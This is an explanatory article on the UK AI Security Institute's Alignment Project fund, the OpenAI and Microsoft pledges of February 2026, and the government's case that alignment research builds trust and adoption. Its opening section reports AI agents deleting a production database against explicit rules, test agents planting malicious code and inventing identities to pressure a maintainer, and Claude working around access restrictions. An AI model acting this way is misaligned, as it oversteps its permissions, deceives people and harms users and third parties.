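# The UK's February 2026 announcement of OpenAI and Microsoft as backers of the Alignment Project

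## AI alignment, the AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project before February 2026

On 20 February 2026, as an AI summit in New Delhi was ending, UK Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy and AI Minister Kanishka Narayan announced that OpenAI and Microsoft would help pay for the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on AI alignment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, runs the fund and launched it in July 2025. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million. The government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, does not include a figure for Microsoft. These and other new contributions brought the fund to over £27 million, up from just over £15 million at its launch.

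### What alignment means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. A case from spring 2026 shows the kind of failure it tries to prevent. The software company PocketOS was using an AI agent, a system that works through a task by itself over many steps. The agent came with the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions ruled out destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, but it deleted the company's entire production database, the live store of its data. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) relays the account of the chief executive, Jeremy Crane. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system that developers use for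 trials) when it ran into credentials that did not match and tried to fix the problem without being asked. This is one customer's version of events, but it describes an agent causing damage nobody wanted despite a written rule against it.

Intentions can go beyond written rules, though, as a second case from 2026 shows. In July AISI was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the worst of them tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI had never told the agents to leave the internet alone or to refrain from deceiving people, because earlier models had not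 seemed to need such instructions. It had also deliberately switched off some of the developers' safety filters, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. The agents therefore broke no explicit instruction, but they did things that nobody who set the task had intended, which is also a failure of alignment under the definition above.

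Most cases are milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal.

All of this came after the fund opened. In July 2025, the case for it rested on thinner evidence. The UK government's official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, cites signs from "small-scale experiments" that advanced AI could act unpredictably or undermine its own objectives, and argues that current training and control methods will probably not be enough for future systems. It seeks research on two questions: how to stop an AI system from carrying out a dangerous action even when it is trying to, and how to build systems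 that do not try. At PocketOS, a barrier that blocked the delete command whatever the agent did might have answered the first question, and a model that never issued the command would have answered the second.

Specialists often call the first line of work "control" and reserve "alignment" for the second. AISI lists them as separate research areas, but the fund pays for both. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who advises the fund, says on the project's AISI-run website that the goals of alignment may be simple to state, but that making them concrete will take a great deal more research.

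### The institute and its change of name

The government set up AISI in November 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It was then called the AI Safety Institute, and the first international AI summit took place at Bletchley Park the same month. At the time of the OpenAI and Microsoft announcement, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

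The AI Security Institute is best known for testing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often before developers release them. In a typical cybersecurity test, staff give an AI agent a simulated network and a target, such as a protected piece of data, and let it work alone. They may turn off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public version, to find out the most a model can do. The institute also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers. It says on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

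The institute gets early access to unreleased models through what it calls close collaborations with AI companies. It therefore depended on the companies' cooperation for a central part of its work before any of them gave money to its fund. Many of its senior staff also came from the same firms. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

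In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that most people at the laboratories mean well but that market forces constantly push them to put speed ahead of caution. Irving also thought progress on safety was too slow given how fast AI was advancing. When Irving arrived in April 2024, most of AISI's technical work was testing models for worrying capabilities and checking their safeguards. A fund for alignment research went considerably further, because it meant paying people to solve a problem that AISI had mostly been measuring.

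Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Yet Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

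Critics gave more weight to the change than to Kyle's assurance. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told UKAuthority in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the defence partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in the military and security services. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* went further, reporting that the institute would abandon its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

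The critics were right about bias, which the government had explicitly ruled out. Their worry about alignment was reasonable at the time, because every example in the February release is of a person misusing AI and the word "alignment" does not appear in it. Ten days later, however, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come not only from malicious users but also "from the models themselves", and described the institute as critical to dealing with them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Alignment Project followed within six months. The government did change its stated reason for supporting alignment work. In the grant notice, it asked for ways to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems", and ministers presented the fund as part of national security.

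### The fund at its launch

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million behind it. The launch release, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, names nine backers besides AISI itself, a backer being any government body, company or philanthropic funder that supports the project with money, computing or other help. Four were public or publicly funded research bodies:

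- the Canadian AI Safety Institute
- the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR)
- UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder of research
- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, joined them, as did Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, which both support new AI safety ventures. The two corporate supporters were Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power over the internet, and Anthropic, which builds frontier models. From the first day, the fund's supporters therefore included a developer whose products AISI tests.

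Researchers could get three kinds of support. Grants typically ran from £50,000 to £1 million per project, and the backers might consider larger ones. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits so that academics could run larger experiments than a university can usually afford. Private investors would provide venture capital to start-ups working on alignment, though the release doesn't give an amount. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies could all apply, with extra terms for companies.

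The AWS credits are an in-kind contribution, meaning support such as computing credits, model access or staff time instead of cash. Such contributions make the £15 million headline total hard to interpret, because the release does not make clear whether it includes the credits and gives no breakdown by backer. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was "delighted" to work with AISI on the project, but the release does not specify what Anthropic would contribute. Transformer's news report on the launch, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, lists both AWS and Anthropic as providing computing, while the grant notice mentions computing only from AWS. Well before Microsoft joined, the government had evidently set a precedent that companies could join the coalition without any public statement of what they were contributing.

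The advisory board had seven experts to guide the fund's direction and research focus. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Shafi Goldwasser of the University of California, Berkeley, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Kolter was also a member, as were Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, and Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University. Another member, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. The release lists the seventh, Sydney Levine, as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

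Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the time. OpenAI therefore had a link to the fund's advisers more than six months before it became a backer. Google DeepMind had one too, though it was not a backer. Such ties are hard to avoid when much of the field's expertise is in a few companies, but they mean that the fund was never fully independent of the industry and that the February 2026 pledges deepened an existing connection.

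Applications for the first round closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November. The launch release also invited more governments, philanthropists and companies to join by offering grants, computing or venture funding, an invitation OpenAI and Microsoft accepted.

### The summit in New Delhi

The ministers announced the new backers at India's AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international AI summits. The first, the AI Safety Summit, met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and concentrated on the dangers of frontier AI. Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. The Indian summit's theme was "Welfare for All, Happiness of All", according to PMINDIA's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*, and it gave most of its attention to development, access to AI and investment. Nolan (2026) reports in *India’s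 AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers said the summit continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris.

Sources disagree on when the summit ended. The Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an Indian government briefing from January, gives its dates as 16 to 20 February. Prime Minister Narendra Modi was to open it formally on the 19th, and the organisers closed the summit's exhibition to the public that day for security reasons. They added Saturday 21 February to make up for the closure and because of public enthusiasm, according to IANS's *India AI Expo Summit to remain closed on Feb 19* (2026). This probably explains why some accounts, including Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), say the whole summit ran until the 21st. The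 state broadcaster's report from that Saturday, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), says the summit itself ended the day before, which matches the British government's date.

The summit's main product, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, came out late on the Saturday, a day after the British announcement. The UK, the United States and China are among the 92 endorsing countries and organisations on the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text. Earlier reports give lower numbers because some endorsers joined late. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later. A year before, the UK had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris, complaining that it lacked "practical clarity".

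Britain committed to very little by endorsing the Indian declaration, which describes its guidelines and principles as voluntary and non-binding and favours voluntary, industry-led security measures. The words "alignment" and "risk" do not appear in it. At the summit, leading AI companies voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve their testing of those systems in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and other risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. Britain announced the money for alignment research separately, and ministers timed the announcement to coincide with the summit.

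## What was announced on 20 February 2026 and what OpenAI and Microsoft committed

OpenAI announced its contribution on Thursday 19 February, the evening before the official announcement. *OpenAI gives $7.5m to UK's global Alignment Project for AI safety* (2026), a report from the regulatory news service MLex, times the company's statement at 18:03 GMT. MLex's summary says OpenAI called the Alignment Project the largest of its kind. However, OpenAI's statement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, says the new money helps make the fund "one of the largest" dedicated to independent alignment research, meaning research done outside the companies that build frontier AI.

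Lammy and Narayan announced the news at the New Delhi summit on Friday 20 February. They were leading the British delegation, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). The government's press release said they were announcing the news "today (Friday 20 February)", and by mid-afternoon that day, Indian time, Republic World's *OpenAI, Microsoft Join UK-led Global Coalition To Safeguard AI Development* (2026) was reporting that they had done so. The government's website dates the release 19 February, probably because of the time difference. New Delhi is five and a half hours ahead of London in winter, so it was already Friday at the summit from 18:30 GMT on Thursday, and press offices often post a story the night before they want it in the morning news. OpenAI's grant was therefore public knowledge on Thursday night, before the ministers'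 announcement.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a third text, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its headline is about the fund's first research grants and it lists Microsoft among six new backers, whereas the government named the two companies in its headline and mentioned the grants further down. The AISI post is the most useful of the three for working out the money. It gives a figure for the new funding, £12 million, and separates the new backers from those that had supported the fund since July 2025. Neither of the other texts does either.

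### OpenAI's grant

OpenAI committed $7.5 million, which it put at about £5.6 million "at current exchange rates", implying a rate of roughly $1.34 to the pound. Most British coverage gives the converted figure, but OpenAI stated the grant in dollars, so its value in sterling depends on the exchange rate when it is paid. A five-cent move in the pound would change that value by about £200,000.

The money goes into the existing fund alongside the other backers' contributions. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that runs research funds for donors, helps administer the grant. OpenAI wrote that its money would not create a new programme or selection process, "nor influence the existing process", and that it would pay for more of the projects that had already passed expert review in the current round. It promised nothing for later rounds and did not offer computing credits or access to its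 models, though it noted that researchers might get computing through the fund. The statement does not include a payment schedule.

These terms matter for whether a company can pay for research without steering it, and OpenAI gave several reasons for wanting the research done elsewhere. What matters for the accounts is that OpenAI's contribution is the only one announced that day with a stated amount, form and use.

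### The rest of the new money

The fund grew from over £15 million at its launch to over £27 million. If the new backers contributed all of the increase, which AISI puts at £12 million, the fund divides roughly as follows.

| Source | Amount | Share of the total | Share of the new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters at the launch | about £15 million | 56% | – |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 21% | 47% |
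| Microsoft and the four other new backers together | about £6.4 million | 24% | 53% |

The shares of the total add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the fund and just under half of the increase. The £6.4 million in the last row is what remains after subtracting OpenAI's grant. Neither the government nor AISI published that figure, and it is less certain than it looks.

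One reason is rounding, since the government described both totals as "over" a round number. If the first total was between £15 million and £16 million, and the second between £27 million and £28 million, the increase could be from £11 million to £13 million, and the remainder from £5.4 million to £7.4 million. AISI's own figure of £12 million would put the remainder in the middle of that range, but AISI presumably rounded it too.

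It's also uncertain who supplied the increase. AISI announced "new partners and £12m in additional funding" but didn't say that the new partners had provided all of the money. An existing backer could have added to its earlier contribution, or AISI could have put in more of its own budget, in which case the new partners' share would be smaller.

It is also unclear whether either the original total or the new £27 million total includes donated computing, such as Amazon's credits. If the new total includes it at some notional price, part of the £6.4 million may not be money. If it leaves computing out, a new backer may have given much more than its share of the total suggests.

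Ministers later described the total as a maximum, "up to £27m", instead of the original "over £27 million". Two weeks after the announcement, Narayan answered a written question, asked by a parliamentarian on 20 February, about the government's readiness for losing control of an AI system. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the answer, which calls the Alignment Project "a funding consortium distributing up to £27m". A second answer on 27 March, also on Parallel Parliament, has the same phrase. The change may only reflect cautious drafting by civil servants, who might reasonably expect some projects to spend less than their full award. Still, it makes any calculation that depends on the last few hundred thousand pounds unreliable.

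### The other new backers

Besides the two companies, four bodies joined in February 2026:

- the AI Safety Institute of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a philanthropic fund
- Sympatico Ventures, an investment firm
- Renaissance Philanthropy

The government and AISI published no amount for any of them, and two of the listings are unclear. Australia was still setting up its institute three months later, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), so the department may have made the commitment on the institute's behalf. Renaissance Philanthropy was already helping to administer OpenAI's grant, so AISI may have listed it for that work, or it may also have contributed its own money.

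Sympatico Ventures' contribution may not be a grant, since the project offers venture capital as well as grants. Unlike a grant funder, an investor that buys a stake in a company working on alignment hopes to get its money back. It is unclear from the public descriptions of the fund whether the £27 million includes any such investment.

AISI's post names fifteen backers, nine from the launch and six new ones, while the press release names fourteen, leaving out the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Canada is unlikely to have withdrawn. The government introduced its list with the word "including", so the list was not presented as complete, and the Canadian institute appears alongside OpenAI and Microsoft on the longer list AISI published on the fund's website. Another Canadian body, the research organisation CIFAR, is on all the lists. At the launch, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had described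 CIFAR and the Canadian institute as joining the British institute in a single partnership. Whoever drafted the February release may have treated them as one backer, or missed a line.

### What Microsoft promised

The public record of Microsoft's commitment consists of a few phrases, which don't specify how much it promised, over what period or on what terms. The UK government wrote in the opening lines of its release that OpenAI and Microsoft "pledge new funding" to the project. It put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million but mentioned only "additional support from Microsoft and others". Lammy called both companies' support "invaluable", Narayan referred to their "fresh backing", and AISI welcomed Microsoft as a new partner.

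The form of the contribution is also unclear. The word "funding" in the opening lines suggests cash, but "support" is broader, and the UK government's invitation to new partners at the launch was not limited to cash. Microsoft runs Azure, one of the largest cloud computing businesses, so cloud credits would be an obvious contribution. Later in 2026, the UK government's home page for the fund offered researchers "cloud computing and API credits". API credits pay for the use of a company's AI models over the internet, and the only credits mentioned in the launch release were cloud credits from Amazon. The API credits could come from Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic, but the page does not name the supplier.

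Nobody from Microsoft appears in the release either, although OpenAI supplied a statement from Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research. Both corporate backers at the launch seven months earlier also supplied statements. Jack Clark spoke for Anthropic, and John Davies of Amazon Web Services explained that its free credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test AI models. Microsoft is the only one of the four companies the government has presented as corporate backers with no representative in the release announcing its support. A quotation does not guarantee disclosure, since Clark gave no figure, but it does put a company's own description of its role on record.

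Microsoft had written about the summit more generally three days earlier, in a post by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (Smith and Crampton, 2026) sets out the company's plans, including the $50 billion it expected to invest by the end of the decade in bringing AI to the Global South. The post also gives figures for much smaller schemes, such as a $5.5 million call for work on African languages, which Microsoft's AI for Good Lab was running with the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the Gates Foundation, with additional support from the British government. It covers safety testing too, mainly the extension of a shared test to Asian languages, but mentions neither AISI nor the Alignment Project.

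This omission proves little by itself, because the post is dated 17 February and the ministerial announcement came on the 20th. It is more significant that Microsoft's index of posts on the subject, *Responsible AI*, has nothing between 9 February and 5 May 2026. An executive may have mentioned the pledge in another channel, but Microsoft evidently did not publish a dedicated statement setting out the amount and terms, as OpenAI did for its own pledge.

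Later official sources do not say how much Microsoft committed either. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) page on the fund and the fund's home page both name Microsoft without giving a sum. Narayan's answers in March gave the overall total without dividing it between backers. AISI does not give sums for most of the other backers, so there is no sign that it made an exception for Microsoft. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to publish its figure.

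This evidence shows only that Microsoft pledged support of an undisclosed amount and form. National Technology News' *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's AI alignment coalition* reported that the company had pledged "an undisclosed amount", which is almost exactly right. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* was also careful, giving the total without attributing any sum to Microsoft.

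Other reports claimed more than the evidence supported. UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* said both companies had promised "millions". OpenAI had, and Microsoft may have, but none of the three original texts supports the claim for both. The headline also misleads because the companies were backing a fund for outside researchers, not the institute's own running costs. Digital Watch's *Microsoft and OpenAI fund UK AI alignment project* said the two companies' contributions brought the total to over £27 million, leaving out the other four new backers. A reader who took that literally would subtract OpenAI's £5.6 million from the £12 million increase and conclude that Microsoft had given £6.4 million.

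The £6.4 million figure is not a reliable upper limit on Microsoft's contribution. It would be the amount Microsoft gave only if the other four new backers had given nothing and nobody else had added money. We can't tell from the available figures whether Microsoft gave a small fraction of that amount or, if the published total excludes donated computing, credits worth more than £6.4 million.

### Microsoft's separate agreement with AISI

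On 5 May 2026, Microsoft and AISI announced a separate research partnership on the safety of advanced AI. They work together directly under that agreement, whereas Microsoft's role in the Alignment Project is to support researchers whom AISI selects.

The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes work on how to test AI systems for high-risk capabilities and whether the safeguards against those capabilities are effective. The partners also planned to study how conversational AI systems interact with people "in sensitive contexts", which the institute treats as part of its research on society's resilience to AI. The post doesn't mention money or the Alignment Project, and none of the work it describes requires Microsoft to pay for anyone else's research.

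Crampton gave Microsoft's account in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It covers a parallel agreement with the American government's testing body and says that the collaboration will include testing Microsoft's own frontier models. Crampton argued that a company can do much of its testing alone, but that tests for national security risks need expertise that only governments have. Microsoft again did not mention the February pledge, even in a section listing its wider efforts to support AI testing and research. Its reference to "new and expanded partnerships" with the two governments suggests that it had worked with at least one of them before, but Microsoft does not describe an earlier agreement with AISI.

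With the May agreement, Microsoft was in much the same position as OpenAI and Anthropic, supporting a fund run by a government body that was also going to test its models. Microsoft is best known in AI for selling products that run on other developers' models, but it also builds its own. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one of them, MAI-Thinking-1, as a general-purpose model for reasoning and assistance with tasks.

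In September, Microsoft again described the relationship in terms of testing in its review of the year, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026). Crampton listed the British institute among several government bodies, including those of the United States, Australia and Singapore, that had worked with the company on better ways of evaluating AI. The post does not mention the Alignment Project.

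## The government's case: trust in AI as the way to wider use

Ministers presented the new money mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. In the UK government's press release, Narayan called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and added that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The government's reasoning is that alignment research makes AI systems behave more predictably, the public trusts predictable systems, people and firms that trust AI use it more, and wider use brings better public services and new jobs.

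Hospitals and councils have to answer for what their software does, so they have good reason to hold back from a system whose behaviour in unfamiliar situations nobody can predict. Patients and residents cannot inspect the system themselves and have to rely on someone else's judgement. A bad failure in one place may also put people off similar products elsewhere, which gives a government a reason to pay for research that no single customer would buy. Because this research takes years, funding has to start well before the systems that need it are built.

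The argument was already government policy. In DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update from January, the government called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation" and listed the Alignment Project among its achievements in that area. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote in a foreword that the ambition was for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

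Narayan took the same message to India. Eastern Eye reported Narayan as saying that the big laboratories might be in the US or China, but Britain and India could become the best places in the world for adopting AI. Narayan named three areas for the two countries to work on together, starting with adoption, followed by research on frontier AI and semiconductors, and then "shaping responsible AI".

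Narayan treated trust as still missing, but Lammy put more emphasis on safety groundwork, which he treated as largely in place. In a UK government release at the start of the summit week, Lammy spoke of unlocking AI's benefits while "baking in robust and fair safety standards". On Thursday, according to Lokmat Times' *India-UK FTA, fantastic foundation* (2026), he was promoting the India-UK trade agreement as a basis for closer cooperation on technology. In Friday's announcement, he said that Britain had already built "strong safety foundations", which allowed it to "start to realise the benefits". Both ministers could be right, since the public may not have noticed the groundwork, but Lammy's version makes it harder to explain why the research is urgent.

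### "Safe, secure and under control"

In the release, the government described the project as an effort towards AI systems that are "safe, secure and under control". It did not define these terms, which mean different things.

"Safe" is the broadest term and the closest to alignment, but it can also cover the harm a system does by perfectly obeying a malicious user. "Secure" can mean keeping attackers out of an AI system or protecting the country from attacks that use AI. The government relied mostly on the second meaning when it renamed the institute in 2025. Its February release called alignment crucial for "the security of advanced AI systems", which sounds more like the first meaning, but didn't explain how alignment bears on security. The two overlap because a model is both unreliable and insecure if an outsider can get it to ignore its instructions.

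"Under control" means that people can watch, correct and stop a system. It is the only part of the phrase that directly addresses a system working against the people who run it, but it doesn't specify who is in control. The AI Security Institute's post about the same news is more exact, describing AI that "remains under human oversight and control". Oversight adds a condition, because people must be able to see what a system is doing before they can decide whether to stop it. On the project's website, the Institute goes further and asks for systems that stay under human control "at every step".

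An earlier version of the phrase appears in the UK government's launch release of July 2025, which describes partners tackling "safety, security, and human control to protect citizens". The February version lists the same three aims without the word "human", which appears nowhere in that release, and its stated purpose is public confidence rather than protecting citizens. In July the government also hoped for progress on "safe, controllable AI that can be deployed with confidence". In February it reused most of that sentence but ended it with "safe, AI that behaves predictably", removing "controllable" but leaving the comma before it.

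Somebody evidently edited the word out. It could easily have been a press officer tidying up, and the headline phrase still conveys the idea of control. But the new wording suits the trust argument better, because customers look for predictability in a product, whereas a promise of controllable AI raises the question of what happens if nobody can control it.

### Two arguments in one release

The February release also contains a second argument for funding alignment research, which doesn't depend on greater trust in AI or wider use of it. The government warned that without continued progress in this research, powerful models might behave in ways that are "difficult to anticipate or control", with consequences for safety and governance around the world.

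This second argument takes up one 30-word sentence. A few other lines mention security or call alignment urgent, but they don't describe any harm. The argument about trust and adoption appears in the summary, the opening paragraph, the explanation of alignment and throughout Narayan's statement. The word "trust" appears five times, and "risk" does not appear.

The launch announcement put more emphasis on the dangers of AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of national security and "the most serious risks AI could pose". Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that highly capable misaligned systems could act "beyond our ability to control, with profound global implications". The government already called trust one of the largest barriers to adoption, but only towards the end of its own text, after the danger and the details of the fund. Seven months later, it put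 the trust argument first and quoted no scientist from the institute, and the only statement from outside government came from OpenAI.

The AI Security Institute's February post argues that realising AI's benefits requires "confidence that powerful systems will do what we intend", and warns that methods that work on current models may fail on later ones. It doesn't mention adoption or jobs. Confidence in this sense depends on evidence about the system, whereas public trust is an attitude that may not match how trustworthy the system is. The ministers' argument holds only if research produces this confidence and the confidence then leads to public trust.

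### Whether distrust holds back adoption

Narayan's department, DSIT, had evidence on why firms do not use AI. Its *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. The table lists some of the barriers that firms named, with the share of firms naming each one and the share of those firms that rated it as significant. The last column multiplies the two to estimate the share of all firms for which the barrier was significant.

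| Barrier | Firms naming it | Of those, share rating it significant | Estimated share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

Firms with ethical concerns took them more seriously than firms facing other barriers took theirs, which gives the ministers' case some support. But few firms had such concerns, and far more saw no use for AI or lacked the skills. Distrust was not among the listed answers, so some distrustful firms may have chosen other answers. The researchers did ask about trust in 100 longer interviews, and most businesses said their doubts had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI.

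The interviews turned up few exceptions, but these closely fit Narayan's argument that unpredictable behaviour leads to distrust, and distrust to less use. One transport and storage business tried AI cameras on its trucks to detect people and moving objects, found them unreliable and did not extend the trial. Media reports of hacking or unreliable systems put some other businesses off.

A later survey of smaller firms supports the ministers' case better. Enterprise Nation (2026), which supports small businesses, surveyed 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees online that May. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* (2026) reports that 21% used AI regularly and that cost, skills and trust were holding the rest back. Trust is therefore among the main obstacles, but alignment research would do nothing about cost or skills.

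Trends over time are harder to reconcile with the claim that trust is a leading barrier, because firms' use of AI rose while the public became more wary of it. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with 10 or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. In the latest survey, 41% of these firms reported no barriers, and cost and lack of expertise were among the main problems for the rest. In a separate survey of 3,510 adults in June 2026, ONS (2026) found that 38% thought AI brought more risks than benefits, up from 26% in November 2023. Only 13% thought the benefits were greater.

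Firms' use of AI nearly tripled while public opinion of it got worse. Trust may still matter, because the managers who choose software may not share the public's views, and use might have grown faster if people had been less worried. Much of the growth was also shallow. Only 10% of the firms using AI told the ONS that they used it extensively, and a firm can let staff draft emails with a chatbot without trusting it very much.

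The ministers' argument is stronger for public services. Just 4% of adults in the ONS survey would trust AI to make decisions in government, and 32% would not trust it with any task. A resident usually can't choose a different council, so a government that brings AI into services needs a degree of public consent that a firm buying office software does not. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, surveyed 3,727 UK adults in 2025. It argued in *What the UK thinks about AI* that public attitudes could hold back the government's whole AI plan, and called for AI systems "worthy of the public's trust" as well as for better attitudes. Even in public services, though, adoption has not had to wait for general trust in AI. According to DSIT's January update, AI already assists with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays.

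### What people are worried about

If distrust slows adoption, alignment research can help only by addressing the reasons people distrust AI. The ONS asked adults how AI might make their own lives worse. The most common answers were difficulty telling whether news or information is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater risk of cybercrime (63%). Nearly half of people under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk.

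Most of these worries are about what people and companies do with AI. A fraudster's fake video usually comes from a system that did what its user asked, and the use of personal data depends largely on what companies decide to collect. These worries do overlap somewhat with alignment. In the cases Anthropic reported in 2026, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data it was not supposed to have, and research that makes models better at refusing harmful requests might help with fraud. But much of the problem would remain even if a model always did what its operator intended.

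Jobs are a more awkward problem, because success in alignment could make people more worried about losing them. An AI system that does a clerk's work exactly as the employer intends is well aligned, and it threatens the clerk's job more than an unreliable system would. Kendall (2026) gave this worry a central place in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* in June 2026. She said that a clear majority of the public expected AI to remove more jobs than it created or improved, and that people would be "far more reluctant to adopt AI" unless the government took such concerns seriously. Narayan (2026) had raised the same fear in *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, ten days before the February announcement, giving job losses and the chatbot Grok "stripping human dignity" as examples of technology slipping out of human control. Narayan also praised the institute's free software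 for testing AI models, but as a boost for open-source developers.

Of firms' complaints about AI, alignment research is most likely to reduce those about errors. Accuracy and data security were among the most common difficulties that firms described to DSIT's interviewers. One small retailer said that AI-written replies to customers were often wrong and led to problems with refunds and false information. Some errors like these occur because a model lacks the relevant fact, and better products may fix them without the fund's help. Others are closer to misalignment, such as when a model presents a guess as knowledge because its training rewarded confident answers.

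The ONS asked about AI's effects on people's own lives, which is likely to draw answers about fraud and job losses more than about the behaviour of future systems. Someone who feared that humans might lose control of AI may have had no obvious place to say so. The survey figures on everyday worries therefore don't show that people are indifferent to misaligned AI.

### Research on future systems and trust in present ones

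The fund is mainly concerned with systems more capable than today's, but people form their opinions of AI from the products they already use. Few customers will read a paper on training methods, so the research will affect their trust only if developers build its results into products and people either notice that the products behave better or hear about the improvement from someone they believe.

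In her June speech, Kendall turned to a quicker way to build trust. She said that trust and reliable tools were "absolutely critical to adoption", and offered support, including an £11 million fund, for the AI assurance industry, made up of firms that check other companies' AI systems. The published speech does not mention alignment. A hospital can use assurance to find out whether a product on sale now meets a standard, which is closer to what a wary buyer needs than alignment research is. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) similarly concludes that transparency and "tangible, reliable benefits" would be crucial to building British confidence in AI.

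Alignment may well matter more to everyday trust as more people use agents. When DSIT surveyed firms in early 2025, only 7% of those using AI used agents. Firms that used or planned to use agents were more likely to report significant barriers (32%) than firms using text tools (18%), though the survey doesn't show that distrust was the reason. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person can still decide what to do with it, but an agent can act before anyone objects, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted a database. Customers who experience something like that will care a good deal about whether their software does what they intended.

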